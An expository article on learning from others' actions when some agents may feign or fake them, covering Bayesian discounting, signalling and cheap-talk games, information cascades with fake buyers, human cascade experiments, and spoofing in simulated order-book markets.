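# Learning from other agents' actions when some of them may be trying to mislead

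## What an action tells a learner, and why it can mislead

Social learning means drawing conclusions from what others do. A diner picks the busier of two restaurants, a trader buys because someone better informed seems to be buying, and a foraging bird takes off when its neighbour does. Software agents that share a market or a road can also learn this way. Social learning is useful because other agents often have evidence that the observer lacks, but it can be exploited because those agents may know they are being watched. The *learner* here is the agent that changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to what others do, and a *manipulator* is an agent that acts partly to influence a learner.

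An action can reveal what the actor knows. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) models agents who act repeatedly, each with private signals, which are pieces of evidence about the world that only that agent sees. The signals influence the agent's actions, so an observer can infer what an agent probably saw from what it did. An action can also reveal what the actor wants. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) use the example of robbers heading for one of several banks while the police try to guess which from their route, so taking the direct route would reveal their target.

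The robbers therefore have a reason to distort their route. In an ordinary control problem, an agent's reward depends on its state, its action and the time. Ornik and Topcu use a belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a, t), which also depends on B, the observer's current belief. The robbers gain if they reach their bank while the police believe in another one, and lose if the police have guessed right. Their best route may begin towards the wrong bank and turn late, when the police have little time left to change their minds. Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of knowledge about L, or about how B changes, to choose better actions. This requires no false statement, since the police may see every step correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Ornik and Topcu hold the observer's way of learning fixed, whereas *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) keeps the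 belief-induced reward and sets the path planner against an observer that itself learns.

### Bayes' rule and a detour

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an action should move a belief. Its most convenient form uses odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid a)}{P(\text{not } H \mid a)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(a \mid H)}{P(a \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds on a hypothesis H after seeing action a equal the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the action if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

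Suppose a delivery robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a road is blocked, then sees another robot avoid it. Robots avoid a blocked road with probability 0.9 and a clear one with probability 0.1, since they sometimes turn off for other reasons. Avoidance is therefore 9 times as likely if the road is blocked, and the learner raises its belief in a blockage to 90%. Now suppose that 30% of robots always pretend to avoid the road, perhaps to keep it to themselves. The probability of seeing avoidance becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the road is blocked and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is clear. Avoidance is now only about 2.5 times as likely if the road is blocked, so a learner that accounts for the pretenders raises its belief to only about 72%.

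The correction applies only to the action that the feigners perform. If the learner sees a robot *enter* the road, that robot is not a feigner, and the ratio is still 9, but in favour of a clear road. A learner that responded to the 30% by trusting every action a little less would give this evidence too little weight.

### Two kinds of caution

Suppose the learner loses 4 points by taking a detour and 5 by driving into a blocked road. Driving on has an expected loss of 5 times the probability of a blockage, so the detour is better only when that probability is above 80%. The learner therefore detours at 90% but drives on at 72%, where the expected loss is about 3.6. The other robot's visible behaviour is the same in both cases, and the learner's choice changes only because the robot might be feigning.

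People use "caution" for both discounting and protective action, but the two can lead to opposite choices. *Discounting* changes the learner's belief by giving an observed action less weight because it may have been meant to mislead. A *protective action* is a choice that limits the loss if the learner is being misled, whatever the learner believes. Here discounting leads the robot to take the road, with a possible loss of 5. The detour is the protective action because it caps the loss at 4 whether or not the road is blocked. If the loss from a blocked road rose to 50, the threshold for detouring would fall to 8%, and the learner should then detour even if it ignored the other robot completely.

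The threshold is an instance of the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, under which protection is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it averts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Six villagers who run up the hill each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars, and a wolf would take perhaps three sheep worth 200 dollars each, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The villagers should therefore run whenever they think a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though as many as nine in ten alarms could then be false. In the fable, they stopped responding when about two in three alarms had been false.

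Suppose the robot can also look up the road before choosing, at a cost of 0.5. At 90%, looking has a total expected cost of 4.1, which is more than that of detouring immediately. If doubt about the signal lowers the probability to 72%, looking becomes the best option, with an expected cost of about 3.4.

Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys similarly give predator alarms near contested food and grab it when the others flee. In the fieldwork that Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) review in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, listeners fled less often from alarms given during competitive feeding, but looked around for a predator about as often as at other times. Looking takes little energy and doesn't require leaving the food. In their own playback study, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt found hardly any acoustic difference between true and false alarms,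 and monkeys reacted to both at the same rate when no food was at stake, so listeners seem to rely on context. It is unclear whether they have learned to distrust the call or whether they ignore all calls while competing for food.

Siberian jays respond to an alarm call according to who gives it. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played hawk alarms to birds at a feeder. The birds left within 0.3 seconds on average when the caller was a former member of their group, and after 9.2 seconds when it was a stranger. The comparison rests on twelve birds. Birds that heard no alarm stayed about 45 seconds, which suggests that the jays did not ignore strangers' calls entirely. It is reasonable for them to give these calls much less weight, because deceptive calls occurred about every fifth day and perched hawks about once in eight and a half months, a ratio of roughly fifty to one.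 But ignoring others' alarms altogether would deprive a bird of useful warnings. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* gives the example of African pied babblers, which defend themselves better by heeding the alarms of another species, the drongo, but have to tolerate the false alarms that drongos use to steal their food.

### Why the share of feigners does not stay put

The 30% figure was assumed, and it could easily change. Feigners avoid the road because they expect others to follow. If the learner stops following and feigning requires a detour, they have no reason to continue. Once they stop, avoidance becomes believable again and feigning becomes worthwhile. Feigners can also change their method. A more thorough manipulator would avoid the road when it is clear and also enter it when it is blocked, if it could tolerate the consequences.

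| Feigning robots | Avoidance if blocked | Avoidance if clear | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the road is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| One in seven, always avoiding | 0.91 | 0.23 | 4 | 80% |
| 30%, always avoiding | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 30%, doing the opposite of what the road warrants | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 63% |
| All, always avoiding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

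With these losses, the learner detours in response to avoidance only if fewer than one in seven robots are feigning it, so feigning works only below that share. If robots take up feigning when it works and drop it when it doesn't, the share that feign should stay near one in seven. At that share, the learner gains nothing from watching other robots, because avoidance no longer justifies a change of plan. With no feigners, watching would lower its average loss from 2.5 to 2.25. If 30% of robots feigned and the learner still took avoidance at face value, its average loss would be about 2.8, more than if it had never watched.

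Which agents fake also depends on which ones stand to gain. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024), agents try to pass a decision-maker's threshold either by improving or by faking a better score, and the decision-maker permanently rejects anyone it catches. When the risk of detection is modest, only agents in a middle range of starting positions fake, and above a certain detection probability nobody does. Honest signallers also adjust to their audience. In Roulston and Smith's model, people comply less as false alarms mount. In its simplest version, a forecaster should warn only when the event's probability is above about 58%, even when protection costs next to nothing.

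A learner that can announce its rule beforehand may exploit this dependence. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer, such as a bank or a search engine, that sees a number x and wants to know an underlying trait η. Agents inflate x in proportion to the weight β that the designer puts on it:

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here γ is the agent's skill at gaming and m is the ease of manipulation. A naive designer who measured x before anyone had a motive to inflate it sets β = 1. Agents respond, the designer re-estimates β, and the cycle repeats. It may settle at a weight of, say, 0.7, which matches the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer does better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6, even though the data gathered under that rule would justify 0.75.

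The reason is easiest to follow when η and γ are uncorrelated. The designer's squared error, as a share of the variance of η, is then (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, where k grows with the ease of gaming and with how much agents differ in their ability to game. The first term is the error from underusing x, and the second is the noise from gaming. Setting k = 0.875 reproduces Frankel and Kartik's illustration almost exactly, with the process settling at β = 0.7 and the error smallest near β = 0.61. The error is 0.875 for the naive rule, 0.30 at the settling point and 0.27 at the optimum. In this instance, most of the gain comes from taking gaming into account at all, and commitment adds a little more. Not every learner can commit, however. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

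### Signalling games

Game theorists model this mutual adjustment as a *signalling game*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the basic version. An informed sender has a *type*, the hidden facts that drive its behaviour, and chooses a signal. An uninformed receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. More broadly, the term covers any strategic setting in which players use one another's actions to infer hidden information. In equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy, and the receiver applies Bayes' rule with likelihoods taken from the sender's actual strategy. The robot's fixed 30% was not guaranteed to match that strategy.

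In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type exactly. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing about it, as in the last row of the table. Many equilibria lie between these two.

Separation usually needs a signal that is easier for some types to send than for others. In Michael Spence's model of education, the standard example, study comes more easily to able workers, so they can study just enough that the less able will not copy them, and employers can infer ability from the diploma. Sobel notes that everyone but the lowest type then puts excess effort into the signal. Manipulation here wastes effort without destroying information. In Frankel and Kartik's model, information is lost because agents also differ in how good they are at gaming, so a high x may come from someone with a high η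 or from someone good at gaming.

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them does not itself affect the sender's payoff. The value of such messages depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests agree. If their interests are wholly opposed, any information that helps the receiver hurts the sender, so the sender would prefer to scramble the message. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, concludes that in equilibrium the message must be uninformative and the receiver must ignore it. More precisely, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that if one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium yields the same payoffs as "babbling", where messages have no connection with what the sender knows. This result can fail if the two sides merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. With identical interests, full honesty is an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin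 (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject the views that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible.

The word "free" is important in that argument, because a bet in poker puts money at risk. Players with strong hands want to bet regardless of what the bet signals, so bets remain informative, and a bluffer can exploit that. *Lying and deception in games* observes that a receiver who ignores the sender cannot be deceived. But in zero-sum games where the receiver sees the action of a privately informed sender, equilibria in which players randomise are typically deceptive.

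People also fall for free messages that, in theory, they should ignore. Crawford recalls the fake army that the Allies stationed in the Thames Estuary before D-Day, after which the Germans overdefended Calais. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he lies in ambush. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. Cao Cao discounts a true signal so heavily that he reads it as its opposite. His error depends on nested models of other minds, in this case what each general thinks the other is thinking.

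### What the learner is trying to find out

What a manipulator can distort depends on what the learner wants to know. The learner may want *facts about the world*, such as whether a road is blocked, a product is good or a share is underpriced. Buyers in a queue, traders reading an order book and learners that pool their findings all want facts of this kind. A few false actions early on can start an information cascade, in which later agents copy earlier ones regardless of their own evidence.

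The learner may want to know the other agent's *type*, such as which side a teammate is on in a team game with hidden traitors, or how badly the other party in a negotiation wants the deal. Misleading actions then hide the actor's type.

A learner may also want to predict another agent's *future play*. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (2018) has each agent keep a probability for every action each other agent might take in each situation, and update it by Bayes' rule after each imperfect observation. An opponent can exploit such estimates by behaving one way while the learner is forming them and another way once the learner relies on them. In repeated games, researchers usually measure the damage by regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same history.

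Finally, the learner may be working out *its own best policy*, the rule by which it will act from now on. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) reviews systems in which artificial agents can reward one another directly. He warns that a learner may be led into policies that do not serve its own interest without realising it is being deceived. A manipulator can therefore change the learner's policy without planting any false belief about roads, types or next moves.

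## A line of buyers in which some purchases are fake

A shop puts a new item on sale. Customers arrive one at a time, and each can see whether the earlier ones bought it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) showed how the customers can settle on the wrong choice even when all of them are honest and reason correctly. Later work added fake purchases to this model.

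### How a cascade starts

The item is good or bad with equal probability. Each customer receives a private signal, high or low, which matches the truth with probability p. The customer then buys or refuses, and everyone further back in line sees the choice but not the signal. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) uses a version in which a customer who finds both options equally good follows their own signal. Suppose p is 0.7.

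The first customer has only their own signal, so buying reveals that their signal was high. If the second customer also has a high signal, they buy too. If their signal is low, the two signals cancel and the probability that the item is good returns to 50%, so they follow their own signal and refuse. The second customer's choice therefore also reveals their signal.

Now suppose both bought. The third customer can infer two high signals. Even if their own signal is low, high signals outnumber low ones two to one and the item is good with probability 70%, so they buy. They would also have bought with a high signal, so their choice no longer depends on their signal and an information cascade has begun.

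The fourth customer can work this out, so the third purchase gives them no new information. They are in the same position as the third customer and also buy, as does everyone after them. The probability that the item is good is 84.5% after the first two purchases and still 84.5% after five hundred more, because only the first two reveal the buyers' signals. A long run of sales can therefore look like stronger evidence than it is.

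Cascades also start early. With p = 0.7, a cascade begins after 3.4 customers on average. A bad item ends up in a buying cascade 15.5% of the time, and a good item in a refusing cascade equally often. Someone who decided alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others roughly halves the error, while pooling a hundred signals would almost eliminate it.

### What a purchase is worth when some are fake

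Poojary and Berry then add fake agents. Each person in the line is fake with probability e, and fakes always appear to buy. Ordinary customers know e but can't tell who is fake.

Until a cascade starts, ordinary customers follow their signals. If the item is good, all the fakes and a share p of the ordinary customers buy it, so the probability of a purchase is a = e + (1 − e)p = p + (1 − p)e. If the item is bad, only ordinary customers with a low signal refuse it, so the probability of a refusal is b = p(1 − e).

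The likelihood ratio of a purchase is then a/(1 − b), which falls as e rises. The ratio of a refusal is b/(1 − a), which equals p(1 − e) divided by (1 − p)(1 − e). The factor 1 − e cancels and leaves p/(1 − p), so a refusal carries as much weight as it would if there were no fakes. The sight of a robot entering the road kept its full weight in the same way.

Since successive likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add up. The weight of one purchase relative to one refusal is therefore

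$$\eta = \frac{\log\left(\frac{a}{1-b}\right)}{\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.2, a is 0.76 and b is 0.56. A purchase is about 1.73 times as likely for a good item as for a bad one, while a refusal is 2.33 times as likely for a bad item as for a good one. The weight is about 0.65.

Customers can now keep a running score by adding η for every purchase and subtracting 1 for every refusal. When deciding, each customer also adds 1 for a high signal of their own or subtracts 1 for a low one. A buying cascade starts when the running score rises above 1, because a low signal then can't bring the total below zero, and a refusing cascade starts when the score falls below −1. With 20% fakes, two opening purchases give a score of 1.29 and still start a buying cascade. But one purchase and two refusals give −1.35, which starts a refusing cascade. Without fakes, the score would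 have been exactly −1, and the next customer would still have bought on a high signal.

### Why more fakes can produce fewer sales

Raising e means that customers see more purchases and give each one less weight. The first effect is gradual, but the second can cause sudden changes because purchases come in whole numbers. Two purchases in a row push the score above 1 when the weight is just above one half, but three are needed when it is just below. With p = 0.7, the weight falls to one half at e ≈ 0.314.

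The size of the drop is easy to check. At this share of fakes, each person in the line appears to buy a bad item with probability f = 0.52, until a cascade starts. Just below the threshold, two purchases in a row start a buying cascade, with probability f². The sequences refusal-purchase-purchase and purchase-refusal-purchase return the score to almost zero, each with probability f²(1 − f), and the line in effect starts again. All other sequences lead to a refusing cascade. The chance S of a buying cascade therefore satisfies

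$$S = f^2 + 2f^2(1-f)S$$

so S is about 0.37. Just above the threshold, the line needs three purchases in a row, with probability f³. It can also survive one refusal among three purchases, in any of three orders, each with probability f³(1 − f). That leaves the score near one half, from where the chance of a buying cascade is again about 0.37. The total is f³ + 3f³(1 − f) × 0.37, or about 0.21. A tiny increase in the share of fakes thus lowers the chance of the cascade they want from about 37% to about 21%.

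Poojary and Berry's formulas give the following values for a bad item and p = 0.7:

| Share of fakes | Weight of a purchase | Opening purchases needed for a cascade | Chance of a buying cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 15.5% |
| Barely above zero | Just under 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.65 | 2 | 26% |
| Just under 31.4% | Just over 1/2 | 2 | 37% |
| Just over 31.4% | Just under 1/2 | 3 | 21% |
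| Just under 48.1% | Just over 1/3 | 3 | 36% |
| Just over 48.1% | Just under 1/3 | 4 | 25% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 0 | No limit | 34% |

Against customers who know e, a manipulator does best with slightly under 31% fakes and can't raise the chance much above 37%. Passing the threshold lowers the chance to 21%, which is still better for the seller than the 15.5% with no fakes.

A very small share of fakes is worse for the seller than none. Poojary and Berry prove this for every signal accuracy, and with p = 0.7 it applies to shares below roughly 2%. A purchase and a refusal cancel exactly when there are no fakes, but even a few fakes make the refusal count for slightly more, so evidence that would otherwise be balanced counts against the item. The loss is larger for sellers of good items, whose chance of a buying cascade falls from 84.5% to 75%.

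These sudden drops depend on everyone's signal being equally accurate. If some customers knew much more than others, exact ties would be rare and different customers would join a cascade at different points, so the drops would probably be smoother. Smith and Sørensen studied richer signals in 2000, in a model with "crazy" agents who always take the same action. But, as Poojary and Berry point out, they did not examine how the share of such agents changes the chance of a cascade.

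### Customers who misjudge the share

Poojary and Berry assume that customers know e exactly. The running score can also be used to work out what happens if they don't. Theَ value of e that customers believe sets the weight of a purchase, while the true value determines how often purchases appear. The last column of this table gives the chance that an ordinary customer who arrives after the cascade has started makes the wrong choice, averaged over good and bad items.

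| True share of fakes | Believed share | Buying cascade, bad item | Buying cascade, good item | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 71% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 81% | 23% |
| 20% | 0 | 38% | 91% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 79% | 24% |
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 97% | 40% |

When 20% of purchases are fake, customers who know this make hardly better choices on average than those who don't, because they buy fewer bad items but miss more good ones. If no purchases are fake but customers believe 20% are, their error rises from 15.5% to 20%. Taking every purchase at face value does much more harm as the share of fakes grows. Once more than roughly three in ten purchases are fake, customers who do this have a higher error than the 30% of someone who ignores the line. Customers who know the share of fakes always stay below 30%, even when nearly everyone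 ahead of them is fake.

The figures for trusting customers may be too low. They are based on the assumption that a refusing cascade is permanent, but fake buyers keep buying during one. A customer who knows about fakes will dismiss those purchases, because no ordinary customer would buy at that point, but a trusting customer, who believes there are no fakes, can't explain them and may take them as new evidence that the item is good.

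The model also makes two other assumptions that help customers. The first is that fake purchases arrive at random, whereas a seller could put them at the front. If customers expect 20% fakes throughout the line, two fake purchases at the start will always set off a buying cascade. The second is that customers can see every refusal. Many shops display how many people bought an item but not how many looked at it and left, so their customers can't see refusals, which are the only actions in the model that are never fake.

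### Fakes on both sides

Bad reviews could fill that gap, but a competitor can fake those too. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds a second group, a share β of the line, who always refuse to buy. Its example is an online shop where, regardless of quality, one group leaves five-star reviews and the other one-star reviews.

Refusals now carry less weight too. With p = 0.7, 20% fake buyers and 10% fake refusers, a purchase weighs about 0.61 and a refusal about 0.76, where 1 is the weight of a single private signal. The thresholds for fake buyers are multiplied by 1 − β, so the drop that came at 31.4% now comes at about 28%. In Han's simulations, a larger share of fake refusers generally made buying cascades for bad items less likely, and the sudden drops became smaller.

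Han's description of the fake refusers as compensating for the fake buyers is too favourable, because the simulations cover only bad items, and even there the trend has exceptions. If each group makes up 20% of the line, purchases and refusals have equal weight, and a bad item ends up in a buying cascade about 27% of the time, compared with 26% with fake buyers alone. For a good item, the figure falls from 81% to 73%. The two groups partly offset each other's bias, but both make the line less informative.

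Neither Han nor Poojary and Berry test their thresholds on sales data. But experimenters have tested how people use the choices of those ahead of them when nobody is trying to deceive.

### How well people follow others

In a typical cascade experiment, participants take turns guessing which of two states is true. Each sees a private signal and the earlier guesses, and earns money for being right. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 of these experiments. It grouped decisions made with the same history and signal, then used the outcomes to estimate how often going against the signal would have been right. A participant with correct expectations should go against the signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. On average, participants did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they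 did so 44% of the time.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this estimate. Weizsäcker had inferred the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy. The inferred and true accuracy can differ considerably in small samples. In four treatments, the estimate even implied that the first person in the line, who had nobody to follow, should go against their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to simulated players who made random mistakes but had correct expectations, and the method made these players look too attached to their own signals.

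They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies. Their data set contained 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95%.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed others when that was better | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of own signal being wrong at which half went against it | 68% | 61% |

The bias is therefore smaller than it first appeared, but still present. When participants' own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. They earned 87% of the possible amount when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their signal. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the best choice is right 65% of the time, tossing a coin earns 77% as much. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call this moderate success. They also cite their own experiment, with almost 20,000 observations in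 a single setting, in which the bias nearly vanished.

### Doubt about the person ahead

These experiments record only which option people chose. To see how far one choice shifts a belief, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, asked students for probabilities and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. They recruited 323 students across all treatments. An object was worth either 0 or 100, and signals about its value were right 70% of the time. The first student saw a signal and stated the probability that the object was worth 100. The second saw that number and stated their own probability, then received a private signal and stated another.

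De Filippis and colleagues express each change of belief as a weight. A weight of 1 is what Bayes' rule prescribes for a single signal, and a weight of 2 means that the student reacted as if to two. These are the medians:

| Evidence | Median weight |
|---|---|
| Own signal, nothing else seen | 1.00 |
| The first student's answer | 0.94 |
| Own signal, agreeing with the belief already stated | 0.96 |
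| Own signal, contradicting that belief | 1.70 |

Suppose the second student sees an answer of 70, also says 70, and then gets a low signal. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so the new answer should be 50. Giving the low signal a weight of 1.70 lowers it to about 36 instead. When other students received two signals with nobody ahead of them, the median weight of a contradicting second signal was exactly 1. The overreaction therefore seems to come from doubt about another person.

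Bayes' rule allows you to trust someone less when your own evidence contradicts them, but your initial belief should already include any doubt about them. De Filippis and colleagues give the example of an investor whose adviser puts a project's chance of success at 70%. The investor doesn't fully trust the adviser and settles on 65%. If equally good evidence then points the other way, the investor should move to 44%. Dropping to 30% would discount the adviser's view a second time.

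They explain the students' behaviour with a model in which people consider a range of possibilities for how reliable the person ahead is. People assume the person ahead is reliable as long as the evidence fits. When it doesn't, they switch to the most pessimistic assumption in the range and reinterpret what they saw earlier. At the extreme, someone who said 70 after seeing the first answer then gets a low signal, treats the first answer as worthless, and says 30.

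Another experiment tested this by asking the second student how likely it was that the first had seen a high signal. When the first student's answer was above 50, the second typically said about 90%. A contradicting signal should lower that estimate to about 87%, but students who saw one most often said 50%.

Only 3.5% of the first students' answers moved in the wrong direction, and allowing for that would lower a belief of 70% to just 69%. These students also had no reason to mislead anyone. Underusing other people's choices is therefore an error in these experiments.

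This pattern would not be sensible caution about fakes either. Someone who suspects fake purchases should give a purchase less weight as soon as they see it and then treat their own signal normally, but the students did roughly the reverse. Their initial weight of 0.94 would suit a line with just under 3% fakes, while their answer of 36 after a contradicting signal would be right only if about half the line were fake. With 20% fakes, the correct answer after that signal would be about 43.

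Reluctance to follow can still help customers further back in line. A customer who sees two purchases and refuses because of a low signal is right only 30% of the time, but the refusal reveals a signal that a cascade would have hidden. With no fakes, the chance that a bad item ends up in a buying cascade falls from 15.5% to about 7% if everyone follows their own signal until purchases or refusals are three ahead instead of two. Waiting for a lead of three also helps customers who wrongly assume that every purchase is genuine. With 20% fakes, it lowers the chance of a buying cascade from 38% to 33% for a bad item and raises it from 91% to 97% for a good one.

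## Traders that learn from an order book containing fake orders

Traders on an exchange can see what others are offering to do, while customers in a line see only what others have already done. A *limit order* is an offer to buy or sell a certain quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody accepts it immediately, it waits in the *limit order book*, and its owner can cancel it at any time. Suppose the highest offer to buy, or best bid, is for 3 shares at 101.01, and the lowest offer to sell, or best ask, is for 8 shares at 101.03. If someone adds a bid for 200 shares at 101.00, demand looks much stronger and other traders may raise their own bids.

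*Spoofing* means placing such an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone trades against it. A spoofer who already owns shares can sell them at the higher price and then withdraw the large bid. This is cheaper than faking a purchase because the spoofer pays only if someone accepts the order, and sellers will take the better bid at 101.01 first. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an alleged case from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In 0.6 seconds, a trader placed large sell orders to push the price down, bought, replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, and sold at a higher price.

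### How a fake order changes a bid

Wang and colleagues simulated a market for one security. Its underlying value fluctuates but tends to return to 100,000 ticks, where a tick is the smallest price step. Traders arrive at random times, make a noisy observation of the current value and estimate what the security will be worth when the market closes. Each also has private reasons to want more or less of the security, so two traders with the same estimate can still gain by trading. A trader places an order for one unit on each visit.

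*Zero-intelligence* traders set their price by subtracting a random profit margin from their own valuation when buying, or adding one when selling. They may accept the best price on offer if it is good enough, but they ignore the rest of the book, so fake orders can't mislead them.

*Heuristic belief learning* traders form their valuation in the same way, but use recent orders to work out what price they need to offer. A buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price P will trade as

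$$f(P) = \frac{T(P) + A(P)}{T(P) + A(P) + R(P)}$$

Here T(P) is the number of recent bids at P or lower that traded, A(P) is the number of sell offers at P or lower, and R(P) is the number of bids at P or higher that failed. A bid of P would probably have traded if a lower bid did, and failed if a higher bid did. An unfilled order counts as a failure once it has waited as long as a trader typically takes to return to the market, and as a fraction of a failure before that. The buyer then chooses the price that maximises f(P) × (valuation − P).

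Suppose a buyer values the security at 110 and is choosing between bids of 100 and 102. The recent record shows 6 successes and 2 failures for a bid of 100, which gives a 75% chance of trading and an expected gain of 7.5. For 102, it shows 9 successes and 1 failure, so the expected gain is 7.2 and the buyer bids 100. A spoofer now adds a bid for 200 units at 101. After a tenth of the waiting period, this counts as 20 failed bids, and the estimated chance at 100 falls to 6 in 28, or 21%. The estimate for 102 doesn't change because the fake order is below it, so the buyer now bids 102. The fake order also misleads sellers, who see demand for 200 units at 101 and so have no reason to ask for less.

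No seller has actually become less willing to accept 100, so the mistake reduces this buyer's expected gain by 0.3. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, the book affects only the estimated chance of trading, and the valuation comes from the trader's own observations, although they describe misled traders as believing that the security is worth more. A spoofer can therefore make these traders give up some of their profit margin but can't make them pay more than they think the security is worth. Traders who also used the book to estimate the security's value would probably be easier to exploit.

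The simulated spoofer keeps a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid for most of the trading period. Without this bid, each side of the book holds about 12 units on average in a market of 28 traders, and about 30 in a market of 65. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer moves its order before anyone else can act, so it never has to buy, though a real spoofer might.

### What reading the book is worth

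A simulation with a fixed mix of traders can't show whether anyone would choose to read the book, so Wang and colleagues let traders choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning strategies. These differ in the margins they demand or the number of recent trades they use. The researchers simulated each mix thousands of times, recorded what each strategy earned, and checked whether any trader would earn more by switching. A mix in which none would is an approximate Nash equilibrium. To limit the number of mixes, they represented the 28 traders by a four-player game, in which each player counts as one trader and each of its three opponents counts as nine. Equilibria found by this method, called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, are provisional because a strategy left out of the simulations might do better.

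Without a spoofer, learning traders appeared in equilibrium in 16 of 18 environments, which differed in the number of traders, the size of shocks to the underlying value and the noise in traders' observations. Learning was most common in markets with many traders, small shocks and noisy observations.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of learning by also searching for equilibria in which traders couldn't learn. With 28 traders, small shocks and accurate observations, traders achieved 99% of the possible gains from trade when they could learn and 92% when they couldn't. With 65 traders and medium shocks and noise, the figures were 98% and 91%. In most environments, learning also kept prices closer to the underlying value.

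Some of this benefit is indirect. In the worst outcomes without learning, all traders demand margins of at least 250 ticks and miss worthwhile trades. With 65 traders, small shocks and accurate observations, traders who don't learn achieve 94% of the possible gains in an equilibrium with these large margins and 99% in another with smaller margins. Learning barely improves on the 99%. In two environments with 65 traders and very noisy observations, traders do slightly better without learning.

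### Who loses from spoofing

Wang and colleagues next ran each market twice with the same traders, arrival times and values, adding fake orders only in the second run. Prices rose in every environment, but by at most a few tens of ticks on a price of about 100,000. The rise was larger with fewer traders. It also tended to be larger when most traders were learners, because learners treated a misled trader's higher bid as evidence. Zero-intelligence traders dampened the effect, and it generally weakened as traders accumulated their own observations.

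With 28 traders, the learners lost 184 in total on average, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. These losses are at most about 1% of the total gains from trade. The spoofer does not trade in this comparison, and a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. The net loss of 165 in the smaller market therefore arose because some units no longer went to the traders who valued them most.

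In a separate test, the manipulator bought one unit cheaply, spoofed for a while and then sold. With 28 traders, it earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without fake orders. With 65 traders, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3, so spoofing added about 4 in each case. In later experiments, where the manipulator could trade more units, spoofing added between 42 and 61, or 9% to 21% of the profit from honest trading.

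Traders might respond to spoofing by ignoring the order book, so Wang and colleagues added the spoofer and searched for equilibria again. The table shows five of the 18 environments, with ranges where they found several equilibria.

| Traders | Shocks | Observation noise | Learners, no spoofer | Learners, spoofer | Share of possible gains, no spoofer | Share of possible gains, spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
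| 28 | Small | Low | 88–98% | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| 28 | Medium | Low | 0 or 58% | 0 | 91% or 98% | 91% |
| 65 | Small | High | 94% | 74–80% | 99% | 99% |
| 65 | Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 98% | 98% |
| 65 | Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0 | 97% | 92% |

Learning survived in 14 environments, usually among a smaller share of traders. Where it survived, spoofing typically lowered traders' gains by about one percentage point of the possible gains or less. The fall is much larger in the last row because learning disappears and traders return to demanding large margins. The search can miss equilibria, however, so learning may not have to disappear there. In this model, spoofing does the most damage when traders stop using the book altogether.

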